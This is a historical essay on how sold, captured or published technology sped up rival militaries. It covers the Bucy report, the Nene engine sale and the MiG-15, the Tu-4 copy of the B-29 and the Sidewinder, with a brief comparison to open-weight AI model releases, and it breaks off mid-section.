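# Historical cases of commercially released technology accelerating rival militaries

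## What counts as time saved, and what can be passed on

Since 1945, governments and companies have repeatedly sold, lost or published advanced technology that a rival's armed forces then used. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union soon after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied an American bomber from examples that had landed on their territory. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western firms sold the Soviet Union machine tools good enough to make missile bearings and submarine propellers. In the 2020s, researchers with ties to China's armed forces have built on AI models that an American company released for anyone to download. The United States and its allies spent much of the Cold War trying to prevent such transfers, mainly through CoCom, a committee they set up in 1949 to coordinate controls on exports to communist countries.

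In each case, the time a rival saved by obtaining an advanced design is the difference between when it gained the capability and when it would have gained it without the design. The second date is hypothetical, so it can only be estimated.

### Lead and time saved

A lead is the time by which one country is ahead of another in a given technology. If one air force flies a certain kind of engine in 1950 and its rival first flies an equal one in 1957, the lead is seven years. Time saved is a different quantity:

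time saved = the date the recipient would have reached the capability unaided − the date it did reach it

Suppose a rival bought a finished engine and had copied it by 1957. If its own engineers would otherwise have built an equivalent in 1960, the purchase saved three years and cut a ten-year lead to seven. If they would have built one in 1957 anyway, the purchase saved no time, however faithful the copy. Evidence that a country copied a technology therefore doesn't by itself show that it gained time.

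The unaided date is always an estimate. A historian can base it on how far the recipient's own project had got, how fast it had moved on similar problems, and how long comparable countries took. The estimate should also allow for outside knowledge, because a country that lags picks up a good deal from general circulation whatever anyone sells it. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a task force advising the US Department of Defense, recommends a similar comparison. When two countries are advancing along the same path, the task force wrote, officials should weigh what the recipient gains immediately from an export against what it would eventually gain from its own efforts and the general spread of technology.

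The task force drew three rising lines on a graph of capability against time, with no years marked on the time axis. The steepest line is for a country with decent industry whose suppliers actively teach it. The middle line is for a country that imports no technology but has decent industry and American levels of research support. The flattest is for a country short of both industry and research. Time saved is the horizontal distance between the line a country followed and the line it would otherwise have followed.

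Sometimes it is unclear whether a rival military used a technology at all, let alone when. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies reviewed the intelligence on Soviet acquisitions. The panel wrote in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that intelligence agencies could only rarely say with relative certainty that Western dual-use technology (civilian goods with military uses) had contributed substantially to Soviet military developments.

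### Five things a rival can obtain

A rival may obtain a finished object, its drawings, the equipment to make it, its makers' know-how, or a published idea, and these vary greatly in how much time they save.

A finished product can be used as soon as it arrives, but making more of them is harder. Reverse engineering means working out how to make a product by taking apart a finished example. The National Academies panel thought it generally unproductive for many kinds of product, including dense computer chips, because the ability to copy often depends more on a country's industrial base and manufacturing processes than on anything visible in the device. The panel noted that American firms setting up factories abroad needed great care and considerable time to duplicate their own products in quantity, even with every process detail and all the equipment. A captured object can still show engineers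 that a design approach works, or help them plan a countermeasure.

Drawings give dimensions and materials, but the reader must already know how to build from them. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for an atomic bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis judged that the gift had little effect on Pakistan's speed, since the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb. He did not measure the effect, and he gave no date by which Pakistan would have succeeded without the gift.

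Production equipment multiplies what a country can already make. It matters most when one special machine completes an otherwise ordinary production line. The Defense Science Board called such a machine keystone equipment. A few can be enough, because each one keeps producing other hardware.

Know-how is the detailed practical knowledge of how to design and manufacture something. It moves through training, long visits and hired engineers, and the task force stressed that nobody can take it back. A country that has it can also improve the product.

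A published idea is very easy to obtain but leaves the most work to do. Part of its value is in showing that something is possible. As Dennis pointed out, anyone starting on an atomic bomb today already knows that one can exist, which the physicists of the wartime American project did not. A published idea also steers effort towards approaches that have worked elsewhere.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

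Some know-how is easy to write down, but people learn tacit knowledge by doing and find it hard to put on paper. The sociologist Harry Collins observed this kind of knowledge in a study of a laser.

A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a new type of high-pressure gas laser in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the design's spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he interviewed their staff and later the North Americans they had learned from. Journal articles, preprints and internal reports existed by then, and several of the people he spoke to had tried to work from written sources alone, but none had got the laser working that way. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had moved staff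 to or from one.

Part of the trouble was that one wire was too long. Collins explained decades later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The long wire from there to the top electrode had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

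The articles fell short for two reasons. The writers left out some details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing and never enough to let anyone else do it. They could not have supplied other details, because they did not know which ones mattered. For example, one laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found those electrodes impossible to make, but an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

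This was a small study of a cheap device, and Collins did not claim that building the laser from written sources alone was impossible. By the time he wrote, one journal article had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build from it, and had begun by telephoning its authors. Collins's footnotes also report that two laboratories working without help, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, so help with that version could have saved them about half a year at most. The simpler version seems not to have occurred to them.

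Tacit knowledge also does not stay tacit for ever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

Whether any of this helps a recipient depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skilled people, suppliers, machines and money it needs to use what it obtains. For example, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised the Libyan government a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis could not see who in Libya could have run it. Libya had already bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in its forces could operate. According to the Defense Science Board, an able recipient has a clear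 goal with resources behind it, competent people who will work on the technology directly, and industry that can supply parts, instruments and machinery. The Board believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these.

The capacity a recipient needs may also be rising. Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. By their account, Imperial Germany could build a battleship to match Britain's Dreadnought, while China has struggled to match American fighters. If they are right, a case from 1947 is a poor guide to one from 2026, at least for manufactured weapons.

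### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's 1976 report is usually called the Bucy report, after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy, then executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments. It dates from the years of détente, when relations between the superpowers had eased and trade had grown. The United States and its allies then approved the export of major automotive and semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it advanced machine tools and computers, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*.

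Bucy's task force set up four panels, for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as transistors and chips. All four told the Defense Science Board that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most, far more than applied research. The jet engine panel found that the critical know-how was in design and development, while for chips it was in manufacturing.

The panels then rated 17 routes by which technology passes from one country to another. They gave the highest rating to turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run.

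| Rank | Route | Ratings for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact; training in high-technology areas | High from every panel that gave a rating |
| 6–9 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how | Mostly medium to high |
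| 10–12 | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mixed, mostly low to medium |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low from all four panels |

Licences appear on the chart three times, at 2, 9 and 13, depending on how much teaching comes with them. The Defense Science Board found that, in general, a route works better the more actively the seller takes part. It admitted that the order was "obviously arbitrary" and warned against treating it as exact. The ratings measure how well each route transfers know-how and include no dates, so they cannot be converted into years saved. Scientific papers are not on the chart, and the nearest entry is commercial literature, in sixteenth place.

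Reverse engineering, the task force found, is rarely an effective way to discover *current* design and manufacturing technology. The word "current" carries some weight, since the know-how that comes with a product dates from when its makers developed it. If buyers learn little by taking a product apart, then an official deciding on a sale need only ask what the product itself lets its owner do. The task force called this the product's intrinsic utility, and preferred it to the buyer's promise about how it would use the thing. A computer that can do weapons calculations can do them whatever the paperwork says. (A US government report disagreed with Bucy in 1985, after Soviet documents had reached the West.)

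The Defense Science Board was not wholly consistent here. Elsewhere in the same report, the task force wrote that the mere presence of large computer installations trains programmers and technicians, whom a government can later move to military work. In that case, the buyer gains know-how by using the product, without taking it apart.

The task force also distinguished evolutionary advances, the small improvements that come from practising a technology every day, from revolutionary ones, which are jumps based on a departure from current practice. When both countries are on the same evolutionary path, the gap narrows with or without export controls, and a government can only try to keep a useful lead for a while. A revolutionary gain is easier to guard because few people understand it at first, and those few know that it is valuable. The task force advised governments to refuse exports that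 would be revolutionary for the recipient and to consider allowing those that would be evolutionary. This depends on the recipient's position, since many ordinary improvements can together amount to a jump if a country far behind receives them early enough.

Most panel members were industry executives. Of the 29 members, 24 came from companies, including Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, counting two from Sandia, the corporation that ran a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government. They knew from experience how hard it is to move a production process. They also had an interest in the answer, since their firms wanted quicker approval for product sales and did not want rivals to sell the industry's secrets. But the Defense Science Board asked for tight control of turnkey factories, joint ventures and teaching licences, all of which earned companies money. The findings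 are therefore expert opinion from an interested party, though not obviously slanted in one direction.

### Model weights and papers

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Developers produce weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers as it processes huge quantities of data. The training recipe is the data, methods and settings the developers choose, and researchers may describe some or all of it in a paper. A developer can release the weights, publish the recipe, or do both.

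Model weights roughly resemble a finished object, which is useful on arrival, and a research paper resembles a published idea or, if it is detailed enough, a set of drawings. Neither comparison is exact, since copying a file, for example, doesn't require a factory. But a government or company that worries about a rival's armed forces has to decide about each kind of release, and people disagree about which gives the rival more. One advantage of engines, bombers and machine tools as evidence is that the recipients' programmes are old enough for their dates to be known.

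## British jet engines sold to the Soviet Union, 1946–1948

Between December 1946 and January 1948, Britain shipped 55 Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet factories copied them, and by November 1950 fighters powered by the copies were attacking American bombers over Korea. British ministers later said the sale had cut Britain's lead in such engines by about two years, a figure that can be checked against surviving dates.

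### The engine gap in 1946

A turbojet compresses the air that enters it and burns fuel in the compressed air. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out of a nozzle at the back and pushes the aircraft forward. A centrifugal engine compresses the air with a spinning wheel that flings it outwards. An axial engine uses rows of small blades that push the air straight back along the shaft. Axial engines are more efficient, but they are harder to build because all the rows have to work together.

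Britain sold the Soviet Union two types of jet engine, the Nene and the Derwent V, which was a smaller version of the Nene. The Nene was a centrifugal engine that produced 5,000 pounds of thrust (about 2,270 kilograms). Rolls-Royce designed and built the prototype in six months in 1944, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Rolls Royce Nene Jet Engine*.

The Soviet Union had no comparable jet engine of its own. Soviet designers had been competing for state money for jet projects since the 1930s (Harrison 2004, *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*), but in 1946 the jet engines going into Soviet fighters were German designs. Plants in Ufa built about 1,300 copies of one of them, the Jumo 004, between 1946 and 1948, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*. The German engines gave about 800 kilograms of thrust each and wore out much sooner than British ones, according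 to *Klimov* (Sukhanovsky 2012), an admiring history approved by the Klimov engine company. The Soviet designer Arkhip Lyulka had his own axial engine, the TR-1, but it was a failure, according to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman 2020).

### The sale

In the spring of 1946, Moscow asked to buy 20 Nene and Derwent engines and the right to manufacture them. It threatened that refusal would damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*.

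Clement Attlee's Labour government needed the money, but its ministers disagreed about the risk. Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, wanted the exports. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might produce copies in as little as three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Air Ministry was less worried. Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and was confident of staying well ahead of any customer.

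The fullest official account of what followed is a June 1953 speech to the House of Commons by A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the government that succeeded Attlee's (Hansard, 1953). Low said that in July 1946 the Labour government classified the manufacturing rights for all jet engines as secret, so the Soviets could not have them. For some months it also withheld an export licence for the engines themselves on security grounds, but granted it after Soviet pressure. Attlee still refused to sell the complete jet aircraft the Soviets had also requested.

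The supply minister told the Commons that Rolls-Royce received permission to sell the Soviet Union 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947 (Hansard, 1948). Another 30 engines, all Derwents, brought the total to 55. Asked why the government had allowed the sales, the minister's deputy said that refusing a licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948). In March 1948, the government banned further exports of aero engines to the Soviet Union.

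Stalin had not expected Britain to sell its jet engines to the Soviet Union. When his officials proposed buying them, Sukhanovsky writes, he asked what kind of fool would sell his own secrets.

### Taking the Nene apart

Soviet engineers began work on their own version of the Nene before any engine arrived. In mid-1946 Vladimir Klimov, whose piston engines had powered most Soviet fighters in the war, came back from the state aero-engine institute with a few journal articles and one photograph of a Nene cut open lengthwise. His team used these to begin designing an engine called the VK-1, aiming for a third more thrust than the Nene. Most of the designers had trained on piston engines and had to take courses in jet theory.

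The British engines went to Factory No. 45 in Moscow. Over two months in early 1947, engineers took them apart, measured the parts, made drawings, analysed the metals and ran long tests, using up six Nenes. Converting the dimensions from inches was difficult because the conversions were inexact, so the engineers had to decide again how tightly each part should fit the next. If a fit was too loose, the engine fell short of its calculated performance, and if it was too tight, parts failed. When Klimov's designers asked to make a few improvements, he told them to change nothing until they had more experience. He later joked that the Soviet copy, the RD-45, differed from the Nene only in its nameplate.

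The turbine blades were the hardest part. They spin fast in very hot gas, and under that load most metals slowly stretch. Rolls-Royce made its blades from Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that a British firm had developed in 1940. Soviet engineers had to find a substitute, which stretched faster. According to Placha Hetman, a Polish aviation writer, factories building the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, rejected more than 30% of the blade castings. He writes that the engines rarely lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls, against 125 for the original, and that building one took 20,000 hours of labour at first and 4,700 by March 1949. The RD-45 initially had the same problems, he writes.

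The Soviets had bought 55 engines with the blades in them, so they would not have needed to steal samples of the blade alloy. They lacked a way to make an alloy that performed as well, and then to cast it reliably. Even so, a popular story has Soviet visitors stealing the secret of the alloy by picking up metal shavings from Rolls-Royce's factory floor on the soles of their shoes. Sukhanovsky recounts a version in which Klimov drops a handkerchief on the shavings and picks them up with it, but dismisses it as baseless factory folklore.

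After studying the real Nene, Klimov's team revised the VK-1. It passed its state trials in early 1949 with nearly 20% more thrust than the Nene, and the government ordered it into production that May. Its service life rose from 100 hours in the first version to 250 by 1952.

### The MiG-15 and Korea

In March 1947, the Soviet government ordered Artem Mikoyan's design bureau to build a fighter around the Nene. The resulting MiG-15 first flew on 30 December 1947, powered by a Nene, and mass production began in March 1948. For its swept wings, the MiG also drew on German research that Soviet forces had found in Berlin, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*.

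MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outpaced every American fighter there until the F-86 Sabre arrived. On one day in October 1951, they put six of nine B-29 bombers out of action, and from November the Americans flew B-29 missions only at night. A British air minister told the Commons that captured parts proved the MiG's engine was a copy of the Nene, and that some examples had extra thrust (Hansard, 1951). The same year, the American general Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that the improved copy was superior to any jet engine the United States then had.

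Rolls-Royce had been right that it would keep developing new engines, and Low pointed out that by 1949 Britain had developed engines along other lines. But engines still in development could not help bomber crews in 1951, when the Soviet Union already had hundreds of MiG-15s and was building more than 200 a month.

### The official estimate

In April 1953, Duncan Sandys, the Conservative Minister of Supply, told the Commons that he thought the sale had reduced Britain's lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Low explained the calculation in June. Officials had estimated Britain's lead in 1946 at about five years. By October 1949, the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons and Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. Britain had been selling the Nene in 1946, so its lead in this type of engine had shrunk to three years or less.

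To turn this into time saved, suppose that the Soviet Union was five years behind in mid-1946. Its engineers would then have matched the British engines of that date, unaided, in about mid-1951:

time saved = mid-1951 − October 1949 = about 1¾ years

Low's date of October 1949 is probably too late. Sukhanovsky puts the RD-45 in the first production MiG-15s, which the factory began building in 1948. According to Smithsonian magazine, Soviet technicians had copies of the Nene in the first MiG-15s 18 months after the first Nenes arrived. Factories were producing whole squadrons six months later, which would be around the end of 1948. With that date, the time saved rises to two and a half years.

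The five-year lead is a bigger source of doubt, because each extra year of lead adds a year to the answer. Low did not say who estimated it or how. Sukhanovsky gives five to seven years as the international norm for creating a new type of engine, which would put an unaided Soviet engine between 1951 and 1953 if work began in mid-1946. This norm is only a rule of thumb, and he uses it to show how quickly Klimov worked. Rolls-Royce, which had already built smaller jets, needed six months for the first Nene.

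| Assumed British lead in mid-1946 | Unaided Soviet date | Saved, if quantity production began in October 1949 | Saved, if it began at the end of 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | mid-1949 | nothing | ½ year |
| 5 years (official) | mid-1951 | 1¾ years | 2½ years |
| 7 years | mid-1953 | 3¾ years | 4½ years |

Two years is a reasonable central estimate of the time the sale saved the Soviet Union, though the true figure could easily be one year or four. Even the ministers' own estimate was long enough to matter, because the Korean War began within that period. By that estimate, without the sale, a fighter as good as the MiG-15 would have reached Korea in the second half of 1951 at the earliest, instead of November 1950.

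Some critics of the sale gave much larger estimates. In 1950 an opposition MP, Air Commodore Harvey, said the engines had saved the Soviets ten to twelve years of research, the time the British had needed. But the Soviet Union started in 1946 with German engines already in production and the knowledge that jets worked.

The two-year figure came from a dispute between Labour and the Conservatives. A Conservative councillor had told a party meeting he had heard that improvements to British jets appeared on Soviet engines within a month. The Labour MP George Wigg asked Sandys in the Commons whether this was true. Sandys said it was not, then answered a follow-up question by blaming the previous Labour government for selling the Nene. He had an obvious reason to make the loss sound large. But he also wanted Britain to export its new Comet airliner, later versions of which had more advanced Rolls-Royce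 engines, so he had a reason not to make engine sales sound ruinous.

Labour had its own reasons to play down the loss. When the air minister described the captured parts in 1951, Emanuel Shinwell, a minister at the time of the sale, replied that intelligence experts had told him the opposite. Another Labour MP said the Ministry of Supply's experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the engines. Neither side published its experts' advice.

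### The objections of 1953

Unhappy with Sandys's answer, Wigg obtained a half-hour debate, which began at 12.43 a.m. He pointed out that the Nene had been on the government's open list, not its secret one. Low replied that the open list allowed the maker to publish an engine's characteristics and performance. The drawings, manufacturing data and know-how normally stayed secret, and the government could still refuse to export the engine to a particular country. Low's reply answers Wigg on the rules, but it leaves open whether the Soviets could have learned nearly as much from other sources, since Britain also licensed the Nene to French and American firms.

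Shinwell had similarly argued in 1950 that the Soviets would have obtained the information somehow. Low replied that they had in fact obtained it from the Nenes. That was true but didn't answer Shinwell, because a government that has just bought 25 engines has little need to steal one. If Soviet agents could have obtained a Nene in France a year later, the British sale saved the Soviets only about a year. Nobody in the debate tried to estimate how much time the sale had saved them.

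Wigg's main argument was that the know-how was the real secret and that the Soviets could not get it even if they got the engine. He had consulted engineers "with reputations to lose", and they had all told him this. In 1976 the Bucy report took much the same view of product sales. Low instead pointed out that the Soviets had an almost exact copy of the engine in quantity production.

The American company Pratt & Whitney spent the war on piston engines and lost five years' work on jets. To catch up, it bought a licence to build the Nene in 1947, according to Time's *The Heart of the Matter*. It delivered its version to the US Navy in November 1948, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. So a strong engine maker with a licence took 11 to 23 months, depending on when in 1947 it signed. Soviet factories, which had no licence, took about 18 months from the first shipment to the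 first copies in MiG-15s. The two end points are not quite the same, and the early Soviet copies were poor. According to Smithsonian magazine, the time before they failed "was measured in hours". Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view of Wigg's engineers. The Soviets' lack of know-how made their first engines worse and more expensive, but it does not seem to have delayed them much.

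One reason is that Klimov had built French piston engines under licence before the war and had already worked on the Jumo. The Nene was also fairly simple, with one compressor wheel and one turbine stage.

The other reason is that the Soviets got more than the engines. Klimov and Mikoyan toured Rolls-Royce's works, where their hosts showed them drawings as well as machinery. According to the supply minister, two Soviet inspectors then checked the engines' final assembly, testing and packing from March to October 1947 (Hansard, 1948). Watching people assemble and test a machine is a good way to pick up tacit knowledge, as the British laser builders found. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* reports that technical documentation arrived with the engines, while Placha Hetman says Soviet intelligence obtained it. Low maintained that the manufacturing rights had stayed secret, and Sukhanovsky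 at one point agrees that the Soviets made their copy without the documents. If the Polish accounts are right, the Nene is a weaker example of what a rival can learn from a finished object alone.

Wigg also suggested that without the Nene, the Soviets might have gone on to develop the Messerschmitt prototypes they had captured, with results nobody could know. Low took this to be the argument, already made in the press, that selling the Nene had helped Britain by diverting Soviet engineers from German axial engines. He could find no evidence that they had cut back their axial work, and said they had used the copied Nene because it was better than any other engine they had.

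The Soviet side of the story supports Low. Under the plan Stalin approved, Soviet industry would practise on German engines, then master the British ones, then build its own with three to eight tonnes of thrust. While Klimov copied the Nene, Lyulka and another designer, Alexander Mikulin, kept working on axial engines, as did a large group of Germans at a plant near Kuibyshev. The plant had about 2,500 staff in 1947, 662 of them German, according to the website Aviation of World War II. The CIA's *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* describes the Germans' work.

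On May Day 1954, large new Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with axial engines that appeared to be far more powerful than the Avon, Rolls-Royce's own axial engine. Soviet designers had no Avon to copy, so if they could build these engines by 1954, they could presumably have matched the Nene's power by then without British help. The sale would then have saved them at most about five and a half years, counting from the end of 1948, which would rule out Harvey's figure of ten to twelve. This limit is uncertain because the designers of the axial engines may also have learned from the Nene. Sukhanovsky writes that the state institute and the engine factories made wide use of British test results on compressor and turbine blades.

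## The B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder missile, copied from captured examples

Neither weapon was a commercial release. The United States refused to give the Soviet Union the B-29 bomber and never offered it the Sidewinder, a small missile that fighters fire at other aircraft and that steers towards engine heat. Soviet engineers copied both from examples that came down on Soviet or Chinese territory. No American firm showed them drawings or let them watch its assembly line, as Rolls-Royce had done with the Nene, so these two cases are better evidence than the Nene of how much a working example helps by itself.

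### How the bombers arrived

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew worked in pressurised compartments and fired its guns by remote control. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the American atomic bomb project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

The Soviet Union had nothing like it. By the spring of 1945 its air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft, but by one estimate only 32 usable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type called the Pe-8. Stalin asked Washington for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme, and Washington refused each time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*

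On 29 July 1944, a B-29 with electrical trouble landed near Vladivostok on its way back from a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Two more landed in November, and a fourth crashed after its crew parachuted out. The Soviet Union was neutral in the Pacific war and didn't want to provoke Japan, so it interned the crews and the aircraft. It later let the airmen slip out through Iran but kept the bombers.

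The US government wanted good relations with Moscow and made no concerted effort to recover the three bombers. According to an unsourced article on the website Weapons and Warfare, the Americans also thought three bombers were too few to matter and did not believe that Soviet industry could copy them. Their belief about copying was reasonable, because the Soviet admiral whose pilots first tested the aircraft reported that Soviet industry could not make its alloys, engines, radar or instruments.

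### Stalin's order

On 6 June 1945 the Soviet government ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29 and put it into production, according to a history of the Russian aircraft industry that draws on state archives (Sobolev et al., 2011). The first copy was to be ready for testing a year later. Stalin also cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber, project 64.

Tupolev, who had been a prisoner of the secret police until 1941, thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy and believed his own design could beat it on range and payload. Stalin insisted on an exact copy because one change would force others, and each would take time. Sobolev and colleagues report that his order allowed some exceptions, specifying Soviet engines, Soviet cannon in place of the American machine guns, and a newer radio, also of American design. Smithsonian magazine describes the engines and guns as later concessions.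 Its account relies heavily on Leonid Kerber, a colleague who admired Tupolev, so it may give Tupolev too much credit for them.

Work began in July 1945 in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield big enough to hold the aircraft. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and kept the third flying. They photographed, measured and weighed each of the roughly 105,000 parts, analysed its material, and passed the part to a team responsible for reproducing it. A thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings.

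About 900 factories, institutes and other organisations took part, according to Smithsonian magazine. Each ministry had to name a senior official who would explain any late or faulty part to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief. When suppliers lobbied to use their own products or methods, Tupolev held them to the Boeing sample. Having the sample avoided many arguments, because nobody had to decide what a part should do or whether the whole design would work.

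Kerber said in 1991 that there was some truth in popular stories like the one in which frightened Soviet engineers copied even the flak damage on the wings. The team did reproduce a repair patch and the exact colour of the interior paint, so that Beria's police could not accuse them of ignoring Stalin, but they changed what they had to in less visible places.

### What the copy demanded of suppliers

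Much of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet mills could not roll because they worked in metric sizes. Engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and then choose a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet. They used sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick, yet the finished aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the original.

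The engines were easier because Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the American firm Wright since the 1930s, and the designer Arkady Shvetsov already had a large engine descended from them. The Soviet bomber used his ASh-73TK instead of a copy of the B-29's Wright engine. Soviet industry copied the American turbochargers, however, which feed an engine compressed air at high altitude. The first ASh-73TKs overheated and lasted only 25 hours.

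Electronics and instruments caused the most delay. According to Sobolev and colleagues, the B-29's equipment took 20 times as much labour to make as the instruments of the Pe-8, and much of it was new to Soviet industry. Moscow first tried to buy radar sets, propellers, bearings, spark plugs, 60 kinds of instrument and other items from the United States, but relations were worsening and the Americans set conditions it could not meet. Soviet factories then had to make nearly everything themselves. They could not make the oversized tyres, so agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West, according to Smithsonian magazine.

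The guns seemed the hardest part to copy. Because the cabins were pressurised, gunners sat at sights behind plastic domes, and electrical computers aimed turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. Western observers thought this system was beyond Soviet industry. The engineer I. I. Toropov reproduced it, to Tupolev's amazement, and adapted it to the heavier Soviet cannon.

### Two years or four

Historians often say the copying took two years, as CBS News did when the Smithsonian published its research. The first Soviet copy, later named the Tu-4, flew on 19 May 1947, and that August three copies flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers thought they were the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared. It was a passenger version that used parts from the dismantled bomber.

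The aircraft that flew in May was a prototype that lacked much of its equipment, and it flew a year later than the order had required. The air force did not accept its first Tu-4 until 31 March 1948, when 59 others stood at the Kazan factory waiting to pass inspection. Kazan delivered 17 that year and 120 in 1949. So it took closer to four years than two to get from Stalin's order to a usable bomber force.

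Boeing had taken about as long to develop the original. The US Army ordered the first prototypes in August 1940, and B-29s entered combat in June 1944. Soviet engineers had a finished example to work from, but Boeing had American suppliers. Copying saved the Soviet Union time only if Soviet industry would have taken much longer than American industry to do the same work from scratch.

How much longer depends on what would have happened to project 64. By August 1944, Tupolev had a preliminary design for an aircraft to carry four tonnes of bombs up to 6,500 kilometres, according to *Tu-4 BULL*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. But the project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Another unsourced article, on Weapons and Warfare, reports that it never got past a mock-up.

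Equipment also delayed the Tu-4, which suggests that Soviet designers needed the B-29's equipment more than its shape. Tupolev could design a big bomber himself, but he lacked the radar, instruments and gun controls to put in it. The B-29 supplied working examples of all of them to copy.

### A copy and an industry

Copying the B-29 gave the Soviet Union both a bomber and factories that could make the parts of a modern bomber. The factories remained useful for much longer than the aircraft.

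The Tu-4 had a short useful life as a weapon. It could reach Europe, Japan and the Near East, but could hit Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. When MiG-15s shot down American B-29s in Korea, Soviet commanders realized that their own version was obsolete too. In 1954 they began replacing it with the jet-powered Tu-16.

In the meantime, the Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver atomic bombs. The country tested its first atomic device on a tower in August 1949, and a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb in October 1951. The aviation historian Walter Boyne argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons "for many years". Even as a one-way bomber, the Tu-4 was enough of a threat to help prompt US spending on new air defences, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile.

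The benefit to Soviet industry was broader. To build the Tu-4, the Kazan factory added three workshops, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 new ones. Suppliers learned to make turbochargers, airborne radar, pressurised cabins for several people, and new alloys and synthetic materials. In a book celebrating the industry's centenary, Sobolev and colleagues conclude that copying the B-29 brought Soviet aviation technology up to Western standards in a couple of years. Smithsonian magazine is more cautious, writing that Soviet aviation remained technologically inferior but had a better base to build on.

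The captured aircraft were only partly responsible for this. Project 64 was also going to have pressurised cabins and remotely controlled turrets, so Soviet suppliers would have had to learn to make them eventually. Stalin also gave the copy a claim on resources across the whole economy, which the 64 had never had. The B-29 gave factories a working example of each part to check their own against.

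The Bucy report later held that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it. The Tu-4 fits this claim even though it was copied from captured B-29s. Soviet engineers could see from the captured aircraft what to make, but they spent years and enormous sums learning how to make it. They could then use that know-how on aircraft that Boeing had never designed. A country that bought B-29s instead would have had its bombers sooner but learned far less.

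### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder was a much smaller project. A team under William McLean designed it at a US Navy test station at China Lake, California. The Navy's weapons offices preferred large radar-guided missiles and tried several times to end the project. McLean wanted a missile no bigger than an existing five-inch rocket, and his team mostly used parts that the Navy already had or could adapt (Young, 2021, *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*). The aircraft that carried it needed no complicated radar. The Navy fired one successfully in September 1953 and put the missile on its carriers in July 1956.

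The Sidewinder first saw combat in 1958, when Communist China and Taiwan were fighting over islands near the Chinese coast. China's Soviet-designed MiG-17s could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American F-86s, which often could not get within gun range. The United States rushed Sidewinders to Taiwan, according to TWZ's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*.

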